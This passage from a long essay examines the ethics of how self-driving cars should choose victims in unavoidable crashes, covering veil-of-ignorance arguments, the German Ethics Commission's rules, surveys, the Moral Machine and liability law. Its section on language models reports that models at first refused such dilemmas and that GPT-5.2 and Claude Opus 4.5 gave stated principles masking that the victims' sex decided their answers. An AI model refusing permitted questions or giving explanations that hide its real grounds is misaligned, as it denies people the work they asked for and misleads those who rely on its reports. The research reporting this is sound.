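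Some evidence suggests that people find the reasoning persuasive once they have worked through it. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports experiments in which participants first considered a dilemma without knowing which of the people affected they would be. Afterwards they made more choices that favoured the greater number, including on a policy for self-driving cars. The experiments ruled out anchoring and ordinary perspective-taking as explanations. But the instructions for the car case, quoted in *Moral Decision Making*, told participants that they had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it made the car stay on its path, and asked them to answer from a purely self-interested perspective. Because the instructions supplied both the odds and the motive, hardly any other answer was possible.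 The experiments show that people can follow the argument and apply its conclusion afterwards, but critics dispute its premise that each person has an equal chance of being any of those affected.

### People who never ride in the car

Real people are not equally likely to be in every position. Someone who can't afford a car, or is too young to travel in one alone, may only ever face these emergencies as a pedestrian.

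Suppose a city has 100 emergencies in which a car must kill either its occupants or pedestrians. In 70 of them, the car carries three people and there is one pedestrian. In the other 30, it carries one person and there are three pedestrians.

| Rule for the cars | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause the least total harm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Always spare pedestrians | 240 | 0 | 240 |
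| Always spare occupants | 0 | 160 | 160 |

Someone who is equally likely to be any of the 400 people involved will choose the rule that minimises total harm. But a person who never rides in a car will choose the rule that spares pedestrians, because 70 people in her position die under the first rule and none under the second. The argument from self-interest gives her no reason to accept those deaths. Telling her to imagine that she might have been an occupant replaces self-interest with impartiality, and leaves open her original question of whether impartiality permits the car to kill her.

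The figures do suggest a weaker defence of the harm-minimising rule. People who only walk and people who only ride both rank it second, so they might well settle on it if they had to bargain. That is a respectable reason for a compromise, though it depends on the mix of emergencies and on each group's power to hold out for something better.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) attached a similar condition to their argument for introducing self-driving cars, in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. Patrick Lin had worried that the cars might save 20,000 Americans a year and kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin replied that a decision is in a person's interest if it lowers her risk at the time, however things turn out. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than going by boat, it is in a traveller's interest to fly, even if the plane crashes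 and the boat arrives. A glued-in windscreen is likewise in a driver's interest, although it will occasionally delay a rescue. But they accepted that this reply fails if there is an identifiable group whose risk goes up. Their condition is much easier to meet for introducing the cars than for a rule for choosing victims, because a safer fleet can lower everyone's risk at once, while a rule for dilemma situations mostly moves risk from some people to others.

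Hübner and White have a more basic objection, which applies even if the odds are equal. The survival lottery, in which doctors kill healthy people for their organs, also improves everybody's chances in advance. If prior self-interest justified the swerve, it would justify the lottery too. A defender could reply that people on the road, unlike the lottery's victim, have already accepted a shared danger. But that reply relies on shared danger to justify the swerve, so the calculation of odds cannot be the whole argument. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether pedestrians count among "all people affected", but their reasoning, as Hübner and White point out, offers no principled way to leave anyone out, since a person is as likely to be a bystander as anything else.

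Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, concludes that a car should not swerve if this puts others at risk, even assuming it is right to divert a trolley from five people to one. He argues from how morality and law divide responsibility on the road, and from the value of having places where people can count on being safe. Someone who wants to minimise harm could accept part of this argument, since safe places also prevent injuries. But Lawlor also defends limits on what anyone may do to reduce casualties.

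### The German Ethics Commission's split

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed fourteen people, among them lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a bishop, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the group. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) contains twenty rules, three of which deal directly with unavoidable harm.

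Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so the car must accept damage to either if this can prevent an injury to a person. Under rule 8, a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the particular situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. The Commission pointed out that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully in German law but may not be culpable, because a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. It did not think a programmer could turn such a lenient verdict into an instruction given in advance.

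Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims, which means justifying harm to some people by the greater number of others it spares. Yet its next sentence allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." This allowance is hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting, because a car that always hits the smaller group reduces the number of injuries by offsetting victims.

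The Commission's explanation begins with a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of the Aviation Security Act. That part had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner that was about to be used against people on the ground. The court reasoned that killing the innocent passengers to save others would treat them as mere instruments and deny them their standing as persons. The Commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the judgment, but said that lawmakers should observe it.

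The Commission then argued that programming a car is different. An officer who orders a missile launch knows who is on the plane, while a programmer is making a forecast about people nobody can yet identify. If a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in the interest even of those it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who cannot be identified beforehand. It therefore thought that programming a car to injure or kill as few people as possible could be compatible with the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution.

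The vaccination analogy fits only some driving software well. A vaccinated person takes a small risk in return for protection, and the doctor doesn't choose whom the injection will harm. Software that brakes earlier is similar, since it makes almost everyone safer and doesn't single anyone out. But software that turns the car towards a cyclist to avoid three pedestrians is responding to where that cyclist is at that moment. The programmer didn't know who she would be, but wrote code that directs the car towards whoever is in her position. The benefits are also unequal, since some pedestrians never ride in cars.

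The Commission itself refused to let the aim of reducing injuries justify sacrificing people. It wrote that human lives must not be offset against each other even in an emergency, and that it is always wrong when an automated vehicle kills or seriously injures a person. In its view, nobody's duty of solidarity extends to dying for others. The Commission thus reached a conclusion very similar to that of the airliner judgment, even though it had explained why that judgment does not fit the case. To reassure manufacturers, it compared a collision avoidance system to an airbag. A death caused by an airbag that inflates wrongly remains a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to prevent it.

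Where several lives are "already imminently threatened", the Commission thought it might be reasonable to require the option in which the fewest people die. It admitted that it had not resolved the question satisfactorily or reached full consensus, and it recommended further study.

Much depends on who counts as "already threatened". Suppose a car is about to hit five people standing close together, and by braking at an angle it can hit only two of them. Forbidding this would be perverse, since no one is made worse off. Now suppose the car's brakes have failed where the road forks, so that it must go left into one person or right into three. All four are in danger, and neither path is the default. The case for hitting the one person is strong, because the car does not bring anyone into somebody else's emergency. The case of the five people in the road and the cyclist in the next lane is different,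 because the cyclist is safe until the car turns. Rule 9 would be consistent if it were read as permitting the car to choose by numbers in the first two cases but not in the last. On that reading, the Commission rejected the least-total-harm view in the cases where it is most controversial. The Commission does not clearly adopt this reading, and the German statute of 2021 does not settle the question, because it bans weighing people by personal characteristics but does not mention numbers.

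### The right to life

Many German lawyers derive the ban on offsetting from the first article of their constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. Not all other European countries have such a clause, and the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights may support allowing offsetting. Article 2 forbids the state to kill, but it also requires the state to take reasonable precautions against known dangers, including those of road traffic.

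A lawyer can use this duty to argue for harm-minimising cars. The state cannot stay neutral, because every policy it might adopt leads to deaths that another would prevent. If it forbids cars to swerve towards the smaller group, it lets the larger group die. If it orders them to choose at random, more people die over time than if they always spared the larger group. If it makes no rule, it leaves the decision to manufacturers, who want to please their customers. Since the state has to justify some loss of life whatever it does, a smaller loss should be easier to justify.

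The same lawyer would say that the hijacked airliner is a poor comparison for the car. Shooting it down almost certainly kills identified people, whereas a car that swerves usually replaces one risk of injury with another. All road users also share the ordinary dangers of traffic, so it makes some sense to ask which rule they would choose in advance. The passengers on the plane and the spectators in a stadium below it don't share a position like that. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, has doubted whether lawyers can keep saying that one life weighs as much as any number of others once the choice is no longer hypothetical.

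This is an effective criticism of the Commission's use of the airliner, but it doesn't establish that the car may swerve. A duty to take precautions against death doesn't obviously permit causing one. The most helpful precedent concerns the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, in which Russian forces pumped in a gas that killed many hostages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. But the authorities used the gas to rescue the same people it endangered, whereas the car would not be rescuing the cyclist from anything. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger argues that the right to life forbids an instruction in software to kill the smaller number. Article 2 probably neither requires nor forbids such an instruction, and the court has not yet heard a case about one.

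### The helmeted motorcyclist

Even people who accept counting lives may object to taking each person's risk of dying into account. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. One is wearing a helmet and would have a 20% chance of dying, the other has no helmet and would have a 30% chance, and everything else is equal. A car that minimises expected harm will hit the rider with the helmet, because her helmet makes her less likely to die.

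Goodall described this problem and several like it in 2014. If the software measures harm by repair costs, the car will hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If it measures injuries, the car will hit the one with the better safety rating, which penalises people for buying a safer car. Goodall also quotes American crash statistics compiled by Leonard Evans, in which a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same collision, and a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognise faces and counted every death equally would therefore hit men rather than women and young people rather than old people. If it counted years of life lost, it might hit old people instead, and either policy could be called harm-minimising.

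There are several replies to this problem, but none fully solves it. The most natural is that the policy ignores long-term effects. If riders learn that cars will choose to hit people wearing helmets, some will stop wearing them, and more people will die in ordinary crashes than the policy saves. A programmer who wanted the least total harm would then program the car to ignore helmets. This is probably right, but the effect might be tiny, since few riders would change their habits because of a choice that a car almost never faces. The policy would also seem unfair to the rider with the helmet even if nobody else ever heard of it.

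One could also accept the result and point out that the helmet still lowers her overall risk, because it protects her in every other crash. But this does not answer her complaint that the car hit her because she took a precaution. Others suggest hitting the bareheaded rider instead, because he was reckless. This abandons the aim of minimising harm and punishes him for riding without a helmet, which is legal in some places.

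The most practical reply is to measure harm more coarsely. The software could give the same severity score to hitting any motorcyclist at a given speed, regardless of helmet, age or sex. Some people would die who might have lived, and the designers would have to admit that they had accepted those deaths for the sake of fairness. Goodall's own proposal goes some way in this direction. For a first phase, he suggested a few rules that most people could accept, such as preferring injury to death, preferring property damage to injury, and giving priority to protecting vulnerable road users. A published safety measure, independent of insurance costs, would cover the cases that these rules leave open. Where the rules conflict or do not apply, the car should "brake and evade". In later phases, software would learn from human judgments within these rules, and would eventually have to explain its decisions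 in ordinary language.

One of Goodall's rules is in tension with his complaint about helmets. The rule is to protect vulnerable road users, so other things being equal, a car should hit a large, well-protected vehicle rather than a cyclist. The people in the large vehicle have also bought protection, yet many who object to targeting people with helmets would accept hitting the vehicle. Perhaps the difference is that a heavy vehicle, unlike a helmet, endangers others. If so, it matters who created the danger as well as how much harm results, and a formula that only adds up harm cannot account for this.

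Fault raises a similar difficulty. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes a self-driving car stopped in traffic while a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. If the car pulls into the next lane, the driver will carry on through a crossing and probably hit a pedestrian. If it stays, it will absorb the impact. Most people might accept a sore neck for the passenger in exchange for the pedestrian's life. But Goodall observes that a car minimising harm should also stay if the impact would paralyse its passenger from the neck down, since even that is a lesser harm than a death. He expected most people to find this unacceptable, because the passenger did nothing wrong and had a chance to get away. A harm-minimiser can give the paralysis a higher severity score, but it can't take into account that the other driver caused the crash.

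### What people approve of and what they would buy

The view is popular in surveys when the car could save many lives. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online studies with participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The same participants strongly preferred cars programmed to minimise casualties, with a median of 85 on a 100-point scale. In another study, approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. Someone who cared only about total harm would be indifferent in that case, so participants were giving the passenger some priority, which saving enough pedestrians could outweigh.

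In a later study, people imagined riding with a family member. They still rated cars that minimise casualties as more moral, but preferred that their own car protect its passengers, even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. The results were similar in a fourth study, with 267 participants. In a fifth, with 376, people judged the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human or an algorithm made it (a median of 70), but they were reluctant to have the law enforce it. In the last study, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with one.

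Gogoll and Müller took these findings as support, since participants were broadly comfortable with harm-minimising cars. The findings are also evidence of the prisoner's dilemma they described, because people want others to buy harm-minimising cars but would not buy one themselves. But this reluctance raises a problem for making the rule compulsory. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warned that if a compulsory rule put buyers off, the delay in replacing human drivers could cause more deaths than the rule would prevent. A regulator who cared only about total harm might then have to allow cars that do not follow the rule.

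It is uncertain how well such answers predict behaviour. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such public surveys, which may not adequately reflect the real situation. People who have never ridden in a self-driving car are guessing how they would feel about buying one, and the scenario presents the car's most alarming feature first. The studies are better evidence that people feel conflicted than of how many cars a company would sell.

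### The Moral Machine

The same researchers then built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pairs of pictures of a car with failed brakes and asked which outcome they preferred. It attracted around 2.3 million users, according to Prospect's *driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018.

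The cases varied in nine ways, such as the number of people, their ages, whether they were inside or outside the car, and whether the car had to swerve to hit them. For each of these, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaging out the other differences. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists all the measures, three of which are directly relevant to the dispute about least total harm.

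| Preference | Difference in the chance of being spared | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 51 percentage points | 76 to 24 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 points | 55 to 45 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 6 points | 53 to 47 |

So visitors to the Moral Machine cared a great deal about how many people died and only slightly about whether the car had to swerve. This fits the least-total-harm view much better than it fits a rule against steering harm onto anyone. It contrasts sharply with the Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues, in which the average respondent would kill a pedestrian only to save more than four occupants. Part of the gap may arise because swerving always killed people on a crossing in the Swedish survey, whereas the Moral Machine varied who died independently of whether the car swerved. The samples also differed, since the Swedish respondents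 were representative of their country and the Moral Machine's visitors were self-selected.

Three features of the survey's design limit what the results can support. Visitors had to choose between two outcomes and could not answer that a characteristic should make no difference, so even a reluctant choice counted as a preference. The outcomes were also certain. Krügel notes that such dilemmas neglect the role of risk in road traffic, and Meder and colleagues found that people's preferences changed with the probabilities. Finally, Hübner and White object that everyone in such pictures is already on the road or stepping onto it. The results therefore cannot show whether people would object to the car driving into a café, and may make harm minimisation look more popular than it is.

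Engineers and other specialists give similar answers for partly different reasons. In *All things equal*, an interview study of experts on autonomous vehicles, 17 participants cited saving more lives as a reason for keeping or changing their opinions about trolley cases. A few also gave a technical reason. They thought a car could predict one person's movements more easily than a group's, so steering towards the individual would have a more predictable result.

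Surveys are useful because they can show whether a philosopher's intuition is widely shared and help a regulator predict whether a rule will cause outrage or keep people from buying safer cars, but they can't show that the majority is right. Moral Machine visitors strongly preferred to spare the young over the old, and they also favoured people of higher social status. Prospect points out that the German rules prohibit using age in this way. Goodall mentions surveys in which respondents placed a lower value on the lives of older pedestrians, and notes that a car which used those values would violate the ban on age discrimination in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' code of ethics. Anyone who cites the Moral Machine in favour of counting lives has to explain, on grounds other than the survey, why its results on status should not count too.

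### Putting the cases to language models

Researchers have since used the Moral Machine's dilemmas to test large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that the models often refused to answer at first because their developers had trained them to avoid such subjects.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of models from several developers, most of them on 10,000 generated dilemmas. He calculated the nine preferences for each model and measured their overall distance from the human results. A tenfold increase in model size reduced this distance by about 21%, and size alone accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer to the human results, especially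 the smaller ones.

Takemoto measured how closely the models' answers matched those of people who visited a website, though he calls a closer match an improvement in moral judgment. A model that matched those people perfectly would favour the young, the fit and the high-status, and a car that used its answers would break rule 9. If non-maleficence requires treating the people in the road as equals, some of the models' differences from the human answers are an advantage.

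Another experiment gives a reason to doubt the models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to answer questions and explain their answers. The explanations generally helped other models predict how the model that gave them would answer in similar cases. But in one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve and hit the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

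About 8% of GPT-5.2's explanations, across medical, business and ethical questions, were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the next answer wrong. In the car dilemma, the stated principle was one that many philosophers defend, and nobody could have told from that answer alone that the victims' sex had decided it. Mayne and colleagues discovered this only by changing one detail and asking again. A regulator who wanted to know whether a car ignored personal characteristics would have to test it the same way, whatever reason its maker or software gave.

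## The view that pedestrians must not pay for a danger the car brings

Adding up the harm from each option ignores who made the road dangerous, and some philosophers think this can matter more than the total. In their view, people who choose to travel by car create a danger and should bear the harm when something goes wrong, so a self-driving car should not save its occupants by running down a pedestrian.

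The German Ethics Commission included a version of this view in the last sentence of its rule 9, under which the parties who generate mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". John Harris defended people outside the car on other grounds in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), an attack on the Moral Machine experiment. He argued that public agreement gives nobody permission to program cars to kill people outside them to save the car and its occupants. If he is right, a majority can't take away a pedestrian's right to life. But the occupant has the same right, so a defender of the view still needs a reason to put the pedestrian first.

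### An unequal collision

Part of the reason for this view is the physical danger pedestrians face. In 2023, 7,314 pedestrians died on American roads, 18% of all road deaths, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In Great Britain, the Department for Transport counted 409 pedestrian deaths in 2024, about a quarter of all road deaths there.

The people in the car rarely suffer much harm in these collisions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 32 km/h, and the two briefly move together. By conservation of momentum, their common speed is 32 × 1,500/1,575, or about 30.5 km/h. The occupant slows by about 1.5 km/h, while the pedestrian goes from almost no speed to about 30 km/h in a fraction of a second and then hits the road.

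A pedestrian's danger rises steeply with the speed of the impact. In *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, Brian Tefft (2013) estimated the average risk using data from 422 American collisions in the 1990s.

| Impact speed | Average risk of death |
|---|---|
| 39 km/h | 10% |
| 52 km/h | 25% |
| 65 km/h | 50% |
| 77 km/h | 75% |
| 88 km/h | 90% |

A 70-year-old had about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit by a car going 19 km/h faster. For an average adult who steps out at 15 m, the risk of death would be below 10% with an impact at 32 km/h, and roughly one in five with the slower reaction and an impact at 48 km/h.

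Hitting a wall is worse for a car's occupant than hitting a pedestrian, but cars protect people well even when they hit walls. American regulators crash new cars into a rigid barrier at 56 km/h, and a belted adult would usually survive that. So if a car in a town must hit either a wall or a pedestrian at the same speed, a programmer who only wants the least total harm will usually choose the wall too. Responsibility for the danger changes the choice mainly where the risks are close to equal, as on Millar's mountain road, or where a full car would have to crash to spare one person.

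### When a person loses the right to be spared

Antti Kauppinen (2021), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues from responsibility instead of physics. He starts from the ethics of self-defence, in which a person is "liable" to a harm if she has lost her right against it through something she did. Harming her would then not wrong her, even if she does not deserve the harm and has not behaved badly. This moral liability is different from owing damages in court.

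Suppose three students racing home jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can miss them only by mounting the footpath and endangering Sven, a pedestrian. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer towards Sven, even to save three people, because their recklessness forced the choice. Now suppose the three are marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent onto an open road that they had every reason to think was closed. A camera on the front of the truck would record almost the same scene, but Kauppinen thinks the runners' rights are as strong as Sven's, so the driver should steer towards him to spare the three.

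To be liable, a person must have been able to know that her conduct might well create such a situation, acted voluntarily, and had a reasonable alternative. The runners could not have known that theirs might. If the students had been fleeing a terrorist attack, they would have had no reasonable alternative.

Even careful drivers meet these conditions. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined a man who maintains his car and drives alertly, but a freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian. He is blameless, but he chose to operate a dangerous machine near other people. Kauppinen thinks it fairer for the person who took that risk to bear the bad luck than for someone who took none. The careful driver's liability is slight, though, and someone rushing a heart-attack patient to hospital has none, because the harm of staying at home would have been too great.

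Kauppinen applies this to Jerry, the careful owner of a self-driving car. The car goes out of control towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. It can either hit her or plunge into a ravine with Jerry, and either choice puts the victim at high risk of death. If Jerry were driving, he might be entitled not to sacrifice himself, since most people think morality leaves us some room to put our own lives first. The programmer can't appeal to that, because her life is not at stake. She has to choose between a person who took a risk and a person who didn't, so the car should go into the ravine.

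Because Jerry is only slightly liable, Kauppinen would prefer him and Janey to share the burden. Since they cannot share a death, the car could divide the risk between them by choosing at random, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of choosing the ravine and a one-in-five chance of choosing Janey. This idea follows from the principle, but the principle does not determine those odds. If Janey were killed, a company would also have to tell her family that the car had chosen her at random.

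Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that an owner like Jerry did only what other owners do and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this clears Jerry of blame, but he still made the choice that put Janey in danger. The reply seems right, although the objection suggests another way to be fair. If all owners take the same risk, they can all pay for the losses through insurance, although this works for hospital bills and not for deaths.

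Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but doubts that it is the whole explanation. When an ordinary car is heading for a bystander, it also seems relevant that the driver would count as killing the bystander if the car hit. Responsibility may also work indirectly, if we treat the user of a self-driving car as doing the harm it does partly because we hold the user responsible for the risk. The students show that a person can lose her claim without threatening to kill anyone, so killing can't be essential in every case. But Woollard's doubt matters for people who ride in cars they don't control. If nobody would say that a sleeping passenger had run someone over, the case for directing the crash at her is weaker.

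### Passengers and operators

Jerry at least owns his car, whereas a robotaxi passenger didn't buy the car, maintain it, choose its software or decide how fast it should pass the park. She ordered the ride knowing cars sometimes crash, and she could have taken the tram, so she just about meets Kauppinen's conditions. But so does anyone who boards a bus, and a six-year-old whose parents put him in the robotaxi doesn't meet them.

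The operator contributes much more to the danger than the passenger does, since it chooses the streets, the speeds and the software, and collects the fare. Kauppinen supports his claim about owners with Nyholm's comparison to managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do. The comparison fits a company that can adjust its fleet and switch it off much better than it fits a passenger with a stop button. But the company isn't in the car, so no manoeuvre can shift the physical harm from the pedestrian to the company. It can bear the cost of repairs, compensation and slower journeys.

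The argument from responsibility gives a pedestrian a strong claim against the operator and a rather weak one against the passenger. It is unclear whether the Commission meant to include passengers among the parties who generate mobility risks. If it meant only makers and operators, its rule would still forbid a company to sell its customers safety by putting people outside the car at greater risk.

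### People on the carriageway

Someone on the pavement is plainly "non-involved". Someone on the carriageway is involved if that means taking part in traffic, but hardly so if it means making traffic dangerous, since people on foot seldom injure anybody else. Kauppinen's test gives a different result because he asks who made it necessary for somebody to face harm, and a pedestrian who runs out without looking has done that.

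The legality of a crossing is a poor guide to whether the pedestrian was reckless. Pedestrians in Britain may cross most roads wherever they like, while in many American states crossing the same way could break the law. A pedestrian's claim not to be run over can hardly depend on which country she is in. An unlawful crossing can also be careful, as when someone ignores a red signal on an empty street and a speeding car then comes round the corner. Respondents in the Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues were more willing to hit jaywalkers, but that may reflect a dislike of rule-breaking as much as a judgment about risk.

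Real carelessness by the pedestrian weakens her claim against some people. If the car could miss her only by hitting Sven on the footpath, it should not hit him. Her carelessness weakens her claim against the car's owner much less, because he also took a risk that turned out badly, and a moment's inattention seems minor compared with the decision to send a heavy machine down the street.

On Kauppinen's account, a small child who chases a ball into the road is not liable, because she cannot foresee what she might cause. German civil law is similar: a child under ten is generally not responsible for damage she causes in an accident with a motor vehicle, unless she acted deliberately. But a car that gave children a stronger claim to protection than careless adults would have to tell them apart by age, which rule 9 forbids in a dilemma situation.

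In a collision between two cars, both drivers have brought a danger to the road. If neither has done anything wrong, responsibility gives no reason to favour either side, and the programmer has to compare harms again. A drunk driver is more liable than a careful occupant of the autonomous car, but his daughter in the back seat isn't liable at all.

Kauppinen's principle has some uncomfortable implications. If two people push a third in front of a car, he thinks the driver should steer at the attackers, if possible, instead of hitting their victim. Few people would want software to do this based on a camera image. Kauppinen doubted that cars would soon be able to read the cues people use to distinguish a cyclist who assumes others will give way from one who hasn't noticed them. He saw two possible compromises. Society could accept that self-driving cars will sometimes hit the wrong person,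 if such cases are rare and the cars save enough lives, or it could require humans to take over in crowded places, which would probably lead to more crashes.

Perception software has improved a great deal since Kauppinen wrote, but a camera still can't show whether a runner followed a misleading sign ten minutes ago. A simpler policy would give every pedestrian her full claim to be spared and keep the car off the pavement. This would protect Sven and prevent any car from deciding in half a second that someone had forfeited that claim, but it would be worse for the marathon runners than Kauppinen would like.

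### The case for the occupants

The Commission refused to require anyone to die for others, and concluded from this that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. It imagined a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff to avoid them, but the Commission, like Millar, objected to a programmer making that choice for the occupant. It also worried that the state could end up prescribing such choices for everyone.

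Yet the Commission immediately repeated that people who are involved in the risks must not sacrifice those who are not. The two statements can both be true if a car may not mount the pavement to save its occupant but need not drive off a cliff to avoid someone in its path. On that reading, the car would brake and, if braking was not enough, hit the children, whom a defender of the risk-creator argument wants to protect.

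In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, firmly favored protecting the car's occupants. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* quotes his advice for a situation in which only one person is sure to survive: "Save the one in the car." Fortune (2016) reported that his reasoning was mostly about uncertainty, since crashes are chaotic and no one can know what will happen next to the people spared when a car sacrifices its occupant.

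Mercedes then told both outlets that the interviewer had misquoted him. Its parent company, Daimler, stated that neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives. That statement appears to reject a policy of putting customers first, but it doesn't specify what a Mercedes would do when a pedestrian is at risk.

Von Hugo's point about uncertainty is reasonable, but it does not justify always giving occupants priority, since a calculation of expected harm already accounts for uncertainty. The outcome for occupants is also often fairly predictable because belts and airbags will protect them, which is a reason to let the car take the impact.

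Another worry is that nobody would buy a car that might sacrifice them. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), firms are unlikely to accept an ethical limit that reduces their profits, because they generally base their decisions on what consumers want. If so, pedestrians will need a law to protect them, because they are not the customers.

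Kauppinen points out that a user who accepts such a car takes on only a minute chance of dying, which is a much smaller sacrifice than agreeing to almost certain death for a stranger. But a pedestrian's chance of being the victim is also minute, so we can't tell from the size of the risk which of them should bear it.

### What German law requires

A German decree of June 2022 (published on Gesetze im Internet) requires driverless vehicles to avoid collisions whenever they can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone else or their own occupants. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it may not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants. Lawyers have nicknamed this second requirement the "Mercedes rule", after von Hugo's remark.

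The rule excludes a car that always saves its occupants, but not much else. A car that always put pedestrians first would comply, and so, apparently, would one that drew lots between Jerry and Janey. It is also unclear how the rule applies when nobody's life is in danger, for example if a car could spare its occupant a broken leg by breaking a pedestrian's leg. Everyone outside the car gets the same protection, from a sunbather in a park to a drunk driver in the opposite lane. This makes the rule much weaker than the last sentence of rule 9, which German lawmakers did not adopt. Few vehicles are likely to have tested the rule so far. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German industry association Bitkom, complains that the move from trials to regular operation has stalled.

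The decree's limit on acceleration is less dramatic but may matter more to pedestrians. Vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, such as driverless shuttles, may not normally accelerate at more than 2.4 m/s², a limit that presumably covers braking. From 30 km/h, a shuttle that brakes at that rate needs 14.5 m to stop, compared with 5 m at 7 m/s². Braking harder protects a person in front of the shuttle but can make its passengers fall. The decree allows vehicles to exceed the limit when the danger to passengers and others makes this necessary, but manufacturers must work out how to weigh a passenger's fall against a pedestrian's injury.

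### Who answers for the injury

A pedestrian's moral claim to be spared is separate from the question of who pays if the car hits her. She may have been careless enough to lose part of her compensation and still have had the right not to be targeted. A company may owe her damages even if nobody did anything wrong.

Under the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle must compensate an injured pedestrian regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure. A robotaxi's keeper would normally be the operating company, whose insurer would pay. The manufacturer may also be liable if the car was defective. German law therefore already makes those who introduce the danger bear much of its financial cost.

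In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, an authorised company will also answer to regulators for how the car drives.

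The United States leaves compensation largely to the states. An injured pedestrian who cannot reach a settlement usually has to sue and show that the operator was negligent or the car defective. In most states, her own carelessness reduces the award. In a few, including Maryland and Virginia, it can bar a negligence claim, so a careless pedestrian in Baltimore may get nothing for an injury that an insurer in Berlin would normally pay for at least in part.

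## The view that the car owes others careful, lawful driving

The German rule that makes a vehicle's keeper pay regardless of fault is about compensation. When a court decides whether a human driver did wrong, it usually looks at how carefully the person was driving. Drivers have a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, and a driver who has met it can still injure somebody without wronging them. Some lawyers and engineers read non-maleficence the same way. They want a self-driving car never to cause a collision through careless driving, but they don't think the car or its makers have done wrong if someone else forces a collision on it.

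On this view, how the car drives in the minutes before an emergency matters more than what it does in the last second. When a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the main question is whether 50 km/h was a reasonable speed for that street. If a careful driver would have been doing 40, the car was already at fault before the pedestrian moved. If 50 was reasonable, the car must still brake, and steer away if it can do so safely, but it has no duty to work out whom it would be least bad to hit.

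### A duty owed to each person

The fullest version of this view comes from the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and a group at Ford. Ford has a policy of always following the law, and Gerdes explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that the project began with the question of whether that policy applies to automated driving. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) presents the group's answer, which treats driving as a social contract. The contract's terms include the traffic code, court decisions and the instructions that judges give to juries. Under California's jury instructions, for example, drivers must look out for pedestrians and control their speed, and reasonable care can include swerving as well as braking. D'Amato and colleagues argue that a car that reliably meets these duties has also met its ethical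 responsibilities.

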